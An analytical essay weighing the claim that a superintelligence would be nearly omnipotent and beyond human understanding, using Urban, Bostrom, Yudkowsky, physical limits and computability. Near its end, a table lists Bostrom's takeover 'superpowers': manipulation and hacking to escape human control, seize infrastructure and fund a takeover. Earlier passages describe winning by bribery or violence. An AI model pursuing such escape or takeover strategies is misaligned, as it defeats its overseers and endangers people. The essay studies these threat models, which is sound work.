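# Would a superintelligence be nearly all-powerful? The argument, the bee comparison and the objections

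## What the claim says and where the bee comparison comes from

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent that greatly exceeds the best human thinkers in nearly every domain. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree as much about what a superintelligence could do as about when one will be built. Some make the near-omnipotence claim, that it could soon achieve almost anything the laws of physics allow. Many of them also make the incomprehension claim, that humans could not understand what it knew or did, even if it explained.

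Urban (2015), in *The AI Revolution*, gave both claims their best-known popular form. Tim Urban published it in two posts on his blog, Wait But Why, the first on 22 January 2015. Knowledge at Wharton lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, thought the posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Ray Kurzweil's book a decade earlier. Luke Muehlhauser, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make such machines safe, agreed with most of what Urban wrote.

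The bee comparison comes at the end of a very short story in the first post, which Kottke (2015) reprinted in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*. After decades of work, an AI reaches the general intelligence of a four-year-old child. Within an hour it produces the theory that unifies general relativity with quantum mechanics, which no physicist has managed. Ninety minutes after that, it is "170,000 times more intelligent than a human". Urban writes that we cannot grasp a mind like that "any more than a bumblebee can wrap its head around Keynesian Economics" (the theory that total spending drives an economy's output and employment). He adds that we call an IQ of 130 smart and an IQ of 85 stupid, but "we don't have a word for an IQ of 12,952".

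A few lines later Urban turns from the machine's knowledge to its power. He argues that if our meager brains could invent wifi, something 100 or 1,000 or a billion times smarter should have no problem "controlling the positioning of each and every atom in the world". It could reverse ageing, eliminate hunger and death, reprogram the weather, or immediately end all life on Earth. Every power that people imagine a supreme God to have would be as ordinary for it as "flipping on a light switch" is for us.

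The story's timetable of two and a half hours is extreme even among people who take superintelligence seriously, but the bee comparison doesn't depend on it. Urban's second post reports a 2013 survey in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty.

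### Intelligence, power, speed and quality

Urban takes his definition of intelligence from the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, who describes "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas and learning quickly from experience. Power, the ability to bring about chosen outcomes in the world, is different, because nothing on Gottfredson's list can by itself move an object or persuade a person. Urban infers from humanity's dominance over other animals that "with intelligence comes power", and much of the argument over superintelligence is about how far that rule holds.

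The standard definition of superintelligence, from the philosopher Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom distinguishes three kinds. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", so it can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of a great many smaller intellects that together far outperform any thinking system that exists today.

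Urban says a machine of the first kind, which thinks like a person but a million times faster, could work out in five minutes what would take a person a decade. He considers speed the lesser advantage. In the second Wait But Why post, he argues that a chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster still couldn't learn in ten years to assemble an intricate model with a set of custom tools, because it lacks whatever lets human brains handle complex language, long-term planning and abstract thought.

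Bostrom thinks each of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually build the others. Katja Grace explains his reasoning in *Superintelligence 5*, her notes for an online reading group on the book. The three kinds are good at different tasks, which Bostrom calls their direct reach, but because each could build the others, all of them could eventually do the same things, which he calls their indirect reach. Which kind arrives first therefore matters little to whether a superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful, but it matters a good deal to whether we could understand it. A person with enough patience could presumably follow a fast human-like mind one step at a time. The bee comparison is persuasive because it involves a difference in the quality of minds, not just their speed.

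Some writers also use "superintelligence" for collective systems that already exist. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports the economist Glen Weyl's view that superintelligence has existed in this form for thousands of years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, writes in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* that "humanity is already collectively superintelligent" and that it is a mistake to look for a future threshold. He calls individual people "only smart-ish" and says a random city-dweller probably couldn't explain a flush toilet. This view has some merit, but it doesn't settle anything about Urban's machine. Bostrom defined superintelligence as exceeding every present-day system, which excludes universities and markets, and the dispute over near-omnipotence is about an agent that meets his definition.

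### What an IQ of 12,952 would mean

An IQ score is a rank that test-makers turn into a number. They give the test to a large sample of people, put the results in order, and fit that order to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who scores 130 did better than about 98% of the population, and someone who scores 85 did better than about 16%.

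An IQ of 12,952 is about 857 standard deviations above the average. On the bell curve, the share of people who score that high is one in a number with more than 159,000 digits. Roughly a hundred billion people have ever lived, and the highest IQ among them would be about 200. IQ ranks people against one another, so a score above that doesn't describe anyone. An older method, which divided a child's mental age by the child's real age and multiplied by 100, doesn't make sense of the figure either, because a ten-year-old with that IQ would have to perform like a typical 1,295-year-old.

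The claim "170,000 times more intelligent" fails for a related reason. The IQ scale has no true zero, so multiplying scores is meaningless, and a person who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as one who scores 70. Urban's two figures are also inconsistent, because even if scores could be multiplied, 170,000 times the average score of 100 would be 17 million.

Urban was surely joking with the second number, but critics still have to answer his serious point, that the gap between the machine and us could be far wider than the gaps between people. It is hard to find a unit for that gap. Grace considers the task of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people working in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. She sees no obvious way to multiply quality by a factor, or to say how search speed would grow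 with IQ. So a figure like 170,000 makes sense for speed, which Urban treats as the minor advantage, but has no clear meaning for quality, where he needs it.

Writers who drop IQ often invent a replacement. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* tries a scale that gives a flatworm 10, a rat 30, a chimp 60, a village idiot 90, an ordinary person 98 and Einstein 100. He imagines computers climbing this scale at a steady pace, reaching rat level in 2020, chimp level in 2035, village idiot level in 2050 and Einstein's level in 2055. The last five years look frightening because he has placed all humans so close together. That placement may be right, but it is an assumption, and the forecast follows from it.

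Kelly (2017), a founding editor of *Wired*, goes further. He argues that intelligence "is not a single dimension", so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. On his blog, The Technium, he complains that technical people, including Bostrom, graph intelligence as one rising line, as if it were loudness in decibels, and then find it easy to imagine the line going up forever. This is a good objection to "170,000 times" but a weaker one to Bostrom's definition, which doesn't require a single scale. If an agent beats the best human mathematician at mathematics, the best negotiator at negotiating, and so on through nearly every field, then it is smarter than people in a clear sense, whether or not anyone can combine the fields into one measure. Kelly could accept this and still doubt that anyone will build such an agent.

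### Where the idea came from

The central argument in Urban's story goes back to a 1965 essay by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called this the intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. That condition assumes we would understand the answer, whereas Urban's bee comparison implies we would not.

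The idea of magic comes from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, whose third law, published in the 1973 edition of *Profiles of the Future*, holds that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. The law concerns how a technology looks to somebody who doesn't know how it works. In Urban's example, a man brought by time machine from 1750 to 2015 might die of shock at the cars, the phones and the live sport from a thousand miles away. But he has the same kind of brain as his hosts, so with some years of schooling he could understand how a radio works. Clarke's law therefore supports a much milder claim than the incomprehension claim, that people would be astonished and at first baffled. It also doesn't establish how much advanced technology can do, since a conjuror who can do very little may still baffle an audience.

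In a 1993 essay, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" for the moment when technology's intelligence exceeds our own, after which, in Urban's paraphrase, normal rules no longer apply. Vinge also anticipated the point about speed and quality. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight.

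Urban's chimp comparison is much like Vinge's dog comparison, but other writers use animals to make different points. The chimp in the second Wait But Why post can learn what a skyscraper is but can never learn that people built it, because to a chimp anything so large is part of nature. Urban says that we likewise could not comprehend what a machine only slightly above us does, "even if the machine tried to explain it to us". Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author with Nate Soares of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses ants. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, quotes him on what happens to an ant heap on a building site: "we're not trying to kill the ants; we're trying to build a skyscraper". Yudkowsky's comparison is about indifference combined with overwhelming force, not about what the ants understand. Bostrom's gorillas, whose survival now depends more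 on human choices than on their own, illustrate dependence, and understanding more would not make them safer.

### Three claims in one line

In Urban's passage, the bee comparison is used to support three claims at once: that people could not understand a superintelligence, that it would overpower them, and that it could do almost anything. Readers tend to accept or reject these claims together, but they are easy to separate, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

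If Urban is right, human beings are incomprehensible to bees. But human beings are far from omnipotent, even over bees, since beekeepers still lose colonies over the winter. People also control the fate of chimpanzees, yet they can't steer a hurricane or stop themselves ageing. Dominating another species takes only a sufficient lead over it, so dominance gives no reason to think that the leader is anywhere near the limits of physics.

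A mind could also overpower people while remaining quite intelligible to them. Under the LessWrong version of AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter describes an AI that imitates ten trillion unusually smart and conscientious humans, each at a hundred times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies to work through. It would not be omniscient, and it would have human-style thoughts that it could explain to anyone who asked. It would also presumably win any contest with the eight billion people alive. The commenter complains that writers keep confusing what even a superintelligence could not do with how far it would exceed us. The post itself is about the limits, and finds that in some domains there are ceilings on what any intelligence can achieve.

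Several writers describe a being that could do almost anything and yet did not overpower us, though this is harder to picture. Bostrom distinguishes an oracle, which answers questions, and a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next one, from a sovereign, which pursues open-ended aims by itself. A genie might have every ability that Urban lists and use none of them unprompted. Kurzweil, who is very confident about reversing ageing and rebuilding the body, expects people to merge with the machines, so that superintelligence "will reflect our values because it will be us". A genie might not stay a genie, but that depends more on motives and control than on ability.

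In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Erik Hoel supposes for the sake of argument that a machine is 100 times smarter than a human at every kind of problem-solving we do. He says he wouldn't be worried if it arrived tomorrow. He thinks the worry casts the machine as "The Protagonist", a character who can find some advantage in any circumstance. Hoel may be too relaxed, but he can grant the intelligence and deny the power without contradicting himself, because they are different things.

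The incomprehension claim even makes the near-omnipotence claim harder to defend. Urban writes in the second post that "there is no way to know" what a superintelligence will do. He then describes at length what it could do: halt carbon emissions, end cancer, turn garbage into fresh meat, make a 90-year-old young. If we understand a superintelligence as little as bees understand economists, it is unclear how he can know any of this. A defender might answer that outcomes are easier to predict than methods, since a beginner can safely bet on a grandmaster to win without foreseeing any of her moves. But that bet is safe because everyone already knows that checkmate is possible and that grandmasters deliver it. Nobody has yet shown that rearranging every atom in the world is possible, or that a superintelligence could do it.

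## The case that a superintelligence could do almost anything

Urban took his boldest line about problem-solving on Wait But Why from "Staring into the Singularity", an essay then almost twenty years old. Yudkowsky published it in November 1996, when he was seventeen, and told a mailing list about it in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996). He wanted the essay to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human". In it he also wrote that there are no hard problems, "only problems that are hard to a certain level of ...". He claimed that some impossible problems would become obvious to a mind very slightly above ours, and all of them to a mind substantially above ours. Urban compares our engineering problems, as a superintelligence would see them, to picking a pencil up off the floor.

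It would be unfair to hold Yudkowsky to these words now. On his website, Yudkowsky calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". But the passage is still the plainest statement of an idea that the near-omnipotence claim can't do without. Urban doesn't set his argument out in steps. It seems to need four premises:

1. Human brains are nowhere near the best minds that physics allows.
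2. Once a machine passes us, it will keep improving and will soon be far above us.
3. A mind far enough above us will find every problem easy, except where the laws of physics rule out a solution.
4. Any feat that physics allows is a problem of this kind, so a mind that knows how to do it can do it.

If all four premises are true, a superintelligence could soon do almost anything that the laws of physics allow. The fourth premise takes the argument from knowledge to power, and it depends heavily on whether a mind that starts as software could gain control of matter, for instance by designing molecular machines. Urban and Yudkowsky focus mostly on the other three.

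### The staircase of minds

Urban's main support is a drawing of a staircase with ants near the bottom, chimpanzees a little below people, and empty steps above us. He says a machine two steps above us would be only slightly superintelligent, yet as far above us as we are above chimps. On the second-highest step, it would be as far above us as we are above ants. He also expects the climb to speed up. A machine might take years to get from the chimp's step to the next one, but only hours per step once it is two steps above us. At ten steps above us, it might climb four steps every second.

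The staircase is persuasive because the step from chimps to humans is real. Our ancestors parted from those of chimpanzees six or seven million years ago, and our brains have the same kinds of cell in much the same arrangement, with about three times the volume. Algebra, contract law and aeroplanes came with that fairly modest change, and a chimp can't want them, let alone produce them. Accumulated culture explains much of this, but chimps accumulate very little culture, presumably in part because their brains differ from ours. So another difference of the same size might well open up new subjects.

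That is only one data point, though, and Urban drew the rest of the stairs himself. Nobody has measured the height of any step. Damien Sullivan (1996), in *PHIL: Counter-Yudkowsky*, raised a related doubt eleven days after Yudkowsky announced his essay. Sullivan thought greater minds might differ from ours only as a computer with a fast chip and a big memory differs from an older one. He saw no evidence for a gap like the one between any computer and a wristwatch. Yudkowsky was also less confident than his essay suggests. He had described only one upward step in any detail, to a mind that takes in all human knowledge as directly as we perceive the things around us. In another message to the list, *Re: Singularity-worship*, he admitted he had invented this step in "maybe thirty seconds", and called his belief that greater minds could do better an "unjustified but probable faith".

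Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) has an earlier version of the staircase that includes a mechanism. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests each change on living bodies. People can ask "what if" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines to run such simulations faster still. The mechanism makes this version more convincing than a drawing, but it also suggests that the big change may happen only once. Once a species can test ideas in the head instead of on bodies, a better mind may just do more of the same kind of testing.

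### From the village idiot to Einstein

Alexander's scale assumes, as Yudkowsky has long argued, that the village idiot is close to Einstein in intelligence. Yudkowsky argues that any two healthy people have the same brain parts, nearly the same genes and roughly the same number of neurons. If he is right, we can't judge how clever a mind could be from the cleverest person in history, and Alexander's forecast that AI will pass quickly from the bottom of the human range to the top is plausible.

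The first of these conclusions seems correct. Natural selection had to produce a head that fits through a birth canal and a brain that runs on about 20 watts, and it would be a strange coincidence if the best possible mind met both conditions. Whether the conclusion about speed holds depends on the skill. In chess, the human range was rather wide. The program Mac Hack entered amateur tournaments in 1967, and engineers took another thirty years to build a machine, Deep Blue, that could beat the world champion. Even where the human range is narrow, that doesn't show how far the scale extends above it.

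### Magic to a hunter-gatherer

Urban repeats his thought experiment about the man from 1750, this time with a hunter-gatherer, and concludes that we should be humble enough to admit that an equally inconceivable change could lie ahead of us.

This is a good argument against being confident that something is impossible when nobody has proved it. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky points out that people sometimes call a thing impossible because someone has proved it so from stated axioms, and sometimes only because they can't see any way to do it. He realised that he had only ever used the word in the second, weaker sense. The hunter-gatherer would have been using it in that sense too if he had called telephones impossible.

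But Urban chose his examples from things that turned out to be possible. Greater knowledge has also shown that some wishes are impossible. A hunter-gatherer might have wished to fly, to talk to a cousin three valleys away, to call the rain and to bring back his dead father. We could grant the first two. Alchemists wanted to turn base metal into gold, and physicists have now done it in particle accelerators, a few atoms at a time and at a cost far above the price of gold. Inventors worked on perpetual motion for centuries, until physicists discovered why it is impossible.

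### Physical room above the brain

The premise that brains are far from the physical limits has the best support of the four. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, and 200 is the usual figure. An ordinary processor's clock ticks at least two billion times a second, ten million times as often. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while light travels at 300 million. A nerve signal therefore takes about a millisecond to cross a human brain. Light covers 300 kilometres in that time, so the parts of a machine the size of Belgium could in principle communicate as quickly as the parts of a brain.

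In *What about the Singularity?*, Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, puts electronics at between a million and a hundred million times faster than neurons. He adds that the brain is many orders of magnitude more parallel than any single computer, because its billions of neurons all work at once. That offsets much of the speed advantage, though he thinks the internet as a whole is not so far behind the brain in parallelism.

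Physicists have also calculated limits on computation. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd worked out the most that a one-kilogram computer in a one-litre box could do. Each logical operation requires a physical system to move between two fully distinguishable states. Under quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to do this, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. So the computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, however the energy is divided among its parts. If the kilogram's whole mass counts as usable energy, then E = mc² gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. According to *Is the Universe roughly-tuned for computing?* (2015), Lloyd's "ultimate laptop" would have a memory of about 10³¹ bits.

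Moravec estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that matching a human brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Lloyd's laptop would be more than 10³⁶ times faster than that.

Seth Lloyd warns that there is no guarantee anyone will ever reach these limits, and by his formulae the laptop would run at more than half a billion degrees. According to the calculations in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, gravity also lowers the maximum speed by three orders of magnitude for a machine that works in parallel, and by nine, to about 10⁴² operations a second, for one that takes a single step at a time.

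A less exotic estimate still allows far more thinking than a brain does on the same power. Landauer's principle, which Lloyd explains, sets a minimum amount of heat that a computer must release for every bit it erases. That minimum is the temperature times Boltzmann's constant times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. At that rate, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for nearly 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Even if each of Moravec's instructions erased a hundred bits, 20 watts could support the thinking of more than half a million brains.

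All these numbers count operations, but they don't measure how much better a mind's ideas become when it can perform a million times as many.

### Whether one step leads to the next

Kelly's objection that intelligence isn't a single dimension matters more here than it did for the definition of superintelligence. "Ten steps above us" only means something if the steps are on a single scale. A machine might improve enormously at mathematics and only modestly at running a hospital, and then the problems in the two fields would not become obvious at the same time.

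Suppose anyway that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. The philosopher David Chalmers analysed Good's argument for an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity*, and in a later reply to critics he identified its key assumption as the proportionality thesis. This is the claim that when a designer's intelligence rises by some amount, the intelligence of the systems it can design rises by the same amount.

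In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the matter as open and compares it with the first nuclear reactor. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If the average had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died away. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had been enough to reach 1.0006 without the delayed ones, the number would have doubled in a tenth of a second. Small differences in the return on each round can therefore determine whether anything dramatic happens.

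He then gives the case that self-improvement would fizzle. For most interesting tasks in computer science, each equal gain in performance requires exponentially more computing. An AI that invests work w in improving itself would then get back only log(w), and reinvesting the gain would add almost nothing. If w is a million, its natural logarithm is 13.8, and after reinvestment the result is still 13.8. Yudkowsky imagines that in such a world, engineers can build a copy of the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

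Yudkowsky offers our own ancestry as evidence for the explosive alternative. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better minds did not require exponentially more selection. He admits in a footnote that this is "incredibly oversimplified", but he reaches much the same conclusion from a longer analysis. This is reasonable evidence about the next few steps above us, which are close to the ones it covers, but very weak evidence about the hundredth step.

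A climb in intelligence could also stall at other points. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), Yudkowsky expected a bottleneck fairly early, because an AI that doesn't yet understand its own architecture can only tune the parts of itself that do the tuning. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes a model in which progress slows near the top, because research yields smaller gains as software approaches the limit of what a given amount of hardware can do.

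The 1996 essay supposes that computing speed doubles every two years of work, and that the workers are machines that speed up with each doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, and the machines would then be infinitely fast. But by the sixtieth doubling, the designers would have to finish a new machine in less time than light takes to cross a ten-centimetre box. The extrapolation may be fine for the first few doublings, but physics rules out nearly all the rest.

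### Are there really no hard problems?

The premise that a smart enough mind would find every problem easy is the weakest of the four. Even if each problem is easy at some level of intelligence, it doesn't follow that all of them are easy at any one level. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. Yudkowsky later noted in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002) that people get bored with problems that would keep apes busy for years, but have harder classes of problems. If the same thing happens at every level of intelligence, a superintelligence would also have hard problems, and we might not be able to state them.

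Computer scientists can prove that some solvable problems stay hard for everybody. For example, a problem might need twice as many operations each time an item is added, so that 20 items need about a million operations and 21 need two million. In a year, a computer running at Moravec's rate for a brain could handle 71 items, and Lloyd's ultimate laptop could handle 193. The laptop is 36 orders of magnitude faster but handles less than three times as many items. Lloyd calculates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the whole universe can have performed only about 10¹²⁰ operations so far, which would be enough for 398 items.

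Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that hardly anyone needs a perfect solution. Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so no computer could ever visit them all, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016 after looking at a tiny fraction of them. Much of intelligence consists of finding good answers without searching everywhere. So although these proofs show that "all of them" is false, they put no useful limit on how badly a machine could beat us.

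### What no agent could do

No agent, however intelligent, could break physical law. A superintelligence couldn't send a probe to the nearest star, 4.2 light years away, and have pictures back within eight years, or run a machine without energy. The claim of near-omnipotence allows for these limits, but Urban's talk of godlike powers does not.

An agent also couldn't literally control the position of every atom in the world. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, and recording where each one is, to within its own width, takes more than a hundred bits per atom unless the machine finds patterns that let it compress the record. An ultimate laptop, which stores 10³¹ bits per kilogram, would need more than a hundredth of the Moon's mass to hold that record. A memory that stored one bit in each atom would need more than a hundred Earths' worth of atoms. Urban presumably means that the machine could move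 whichever atoms it cared about, and this storage limit doesn't rule that out.

Some questions have no general method of solution. In 1936 Turing proved that no step-by-step procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, someone could use it to write a program D that reads the text of any program, finds out whether that program would stop on reading its own text, and does the opposite, running forever if the program would stop and stopping if it would run forever. On reading its own text, D would then stop if and only if it ran forever. This is a contradiction, so the procedure can't exist. The proof covers any agent whose thinking a computer could imitate, but a superintelligence might still settle the question for millions of programs that baffle us.

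Other questions can't be answered from the available evidence. If two spies scramble a message with a random key of the same length, and burn the key after using it once, the scrambled text fits every possible message of that length equally well. A superintelligence might guess the message from what it knew about the spies, but it would learn only the message's length from the text.

A superintelligence also can't win from a losing position if its opponent plays correctly. In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing objects from heaps, as many as they like from one heap at a time, and whoever takes the last object wins. If the heaps contain one, two and three objects, the player who has to move will lose to anybody who knows a rule that a child can learn. More intelligence doesn't help, because there is no winning move. The superintelligence could still hope that its opponent makes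 a mistake, or offer a bribe, and people who fear superintelligence tend to think that real life offers many opportunities like these.

### What is left of the claim

Very little on Urban's list of feats has been proven impossible. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who said that the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, but that biologists have found nothing that makes death inevitable. Feynman also argued in 1959 that the principles of physics don't forbid arranging matter atom by atom. So reversing ageing and turning garbage into meat may both be possible, and the limits on computing are far too loose to rule them out.

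If a feat remains open, nobody has shown it to be impossible, but a superintelligence still might not be able to achieve it. Defenders can reasonably say that physics leaves enormous room for faster minds and probably for better ones, and that such minds would very likely do some things that today's experts call impossible. But they can't say which things, and neither the staircase nor the laws of computing gives any reason to expect "almost anything". Bostrom's version, which Urban also quotes, is more careful. He finds it hard to think of a problem that a superintelligence couldn't "either solve or at least help us solve". This is a weaker claim, because even a good hospital administrator helps to solve the problem of disease.

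The word "soon" is even harder to defend. A superintelligence might work out in an afternoon how to keep people healthy until they are 200, but it would have to wait more than a century to confirm that the method worked.

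## The case that it need only find strategies people cannot foresee

To defeat humanity, a superintelligence would only have to be better than we are at finding ways to win, which is far short of omnipotence. It would have a further advantage if nobody had thought to guard against its best methods. This view is more careful than Urban's because it allows the machine to have many limits and doesn't require it to reverse ageing or rearrange the world's atoms.

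Yudkowsky developed a vocabulary for this argument on Arbital, a site of explanatory articles that he helped to set up. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable when people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds, and so can't say precisely what it could and couldn't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the people and the setting. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board to a novice, because he can't imagine everything it might play, but he can be sure that it won't reach out and upset the board.

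### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky also describes a stronger property, strong uncontainability. If an agent has it, we wouldn't recognise its best strategies as working even if somebody showed them to us in advance. His example is a person of the eleventh century who wants to cool her house. She can think of solutions such as bringing cold water from the river and running it over the surfaces around her, but if somebody showed her the design of an air conditioner, she wouldn't recognise that it would work.

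A pump squeezes a gas, which makes it hot. The hot gas flows through a coil outside the house, where it gives up heat to the air and turns into a liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow valve into a second coil indoors, where the much lower pressure lets it boil. Boiling takes heat out of the room, and the gas goes back to the pump. To see why this would cool a house, she would need to know that compressing a gas heats it, that a liquid boils at a lower temperature under lower pressure, that boiling absorbs a great deal of heat, and that electricity can drive a motor. She knows that wet skin feels cold in a breeze, which is a hint of the third fact. But Joseph Black didn't measure the heat that boiling absorbs until the 1760s, and Willis Carrier designed the first modern air conditioner in 1902. All she can see in the design is a box of pipes with no ice in it and one end that gets hot,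 so it would be reasonable for her to prefer the river.

Like Urban's man from 1750, she could understand the facts but doesn't know them, so a superintelligence could beat us in this way even if it could explain everything to us afterwards.

The example also leaves out how people learned these facts. It took a great many people nine centuries of experiments to be able to build an air conditioner, and the example doesn't show how quickly one very clever agent could gain a similar lead.

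There are two main reasons to expect that such a lead is possible. First, as Urban's hunter-gatherer shows, ours is unlikely to be the first generation with no important facts left to find. Second, some subjects, such as human psychology, are complicated and poorly understood, and the tricks people have already found in them were often surprising. But other subjects are well understood, and chemists know the rules of theirs precisely enough to say that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The absence of visitors from elsewhere in the universe is also weak evidence against undiscovered physics that would allow travel faster than light. A superintelligence might therefore be strongly uncontainable in one field and quite containable in another.

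### Tic-tac-toe and the real world

Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 possible positions, and a child can learn to play it perfectly. Two perfect players always draw, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a competent human.

*Rich domain* defines a domain as rich if it has too many strategies, too irregularly arranged, for us to search them all, and if the rules we know don't let us easily prove that a given goal can't be achieved. Its examples run from narrow to rich: tic-tac-toe as a pure set of rules, then chess, then Go, then tic-tac-toe in the real world, then the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole.

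Real-world tic-tac-toe leaves more room for unforeseen strategies than the abstract game of Go, because the players can also act on each other and their surroundings. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the other player in the face. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win at chess without playing better chess, including annoying the opponent, drugging him, bribing the referees and switching the pieces while he looks away.

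The radio example has a real precedent. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an experiment in which a program evolved electronic circuits by trial and error. They wanted a circuit that generated a steady oscillation. One circuit succeeded without generating an oscillation itself, by using its wiring as an aerial to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers.

But that program was far stupider than the engineers it surprised. As Yudkowsky points out, an agent can be less competent than people overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches where they don't look. So surprising people doesn't by itself show that an agent is powerful. Also, not every connection between things gives an agent a way to control them. A thrown pebble's gravity tugs on the Moon, but nobody could use that to steer anything.

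Arbital's estimate is also more modest than the examples suggest. It puts the chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable at one in three or higher, except for a machine that can only report which statements follow from the standard axioms of mathematics.

### Why the winner is easier to predict than the moves

Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human being with artificially boosted intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Chess players similarly can't predict exactly where Deep Blue will move. If they could, they could play as well as it does by making the same moves. Its programmers had to give up predicting its moves in order to build a machine that played better than they did. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, they still knew that it would try to win, and people who see a chess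 program get stronger become surer that it will win and less sure what it will play.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* resolves this apparent contradiction with a thought experiment. Suppose that on every turn you write down a probability for each of Deep Blue's possible moves. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is the same for both players, but your forecast for the game is different. If Deep Blue makes a move you had given a 2% chance, you suspect it has seen something you missed, and you expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you assume it has blundered. You can't say which moves Deep Blue will make, but you know it will choose them because they help it win.

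Chess ratings let us estimate how a match will go without predicting any of its moves. In the Elo system, a player rated d points below an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, where a draw counts as half a point. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, gives ratings of 2,853 for the top human player, Magnus Carlsen, and an estimated 3,549 for the program Stockfish 14. Carlsen is 696 points lower, so he should score about 1.8 points in a hundred games. titotal warns that such estimates are crude when the gap is very large, but Stockfish is still the clear favorite.

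If we found a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables, we could infer that very clever builders wanted to move energy around, even if we had no idea why. A bumblebee in an economist's office couldn't make a similar inference. This example is a good answer to people who say that we can know nothing about minds above our own, a view that Urban comes close to and Arbital rejects.

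But Stockfish is a good bet for reasons that may not apply to a superintelligence. We know what Stockfish is trying to do, the two sides start with equal forces, and it has beaten strong players many times from that position. With unequal forces, the human may be the better bet. By one calculation in *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a grandmaster should reliably beat the program AlphaZero if AlphaZero starts without its queen. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence that turned against humanity would start with forces equal to ours.

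### Six superpowers, or three hundred million workers

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. The notes in *Superintelligence 8*, from Grace's reading group, give a use for each.

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
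| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

A machine needn't start with all six abilities. One that was very good at AI research might be able to give itself the social skills it lacked. The list is useful because it breaks "it will find a way" into abilities that people can study one at a time, but it doesn't show that any machine will have them. Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation, so a machine with the strategizing superpower would out-plan us by definition.

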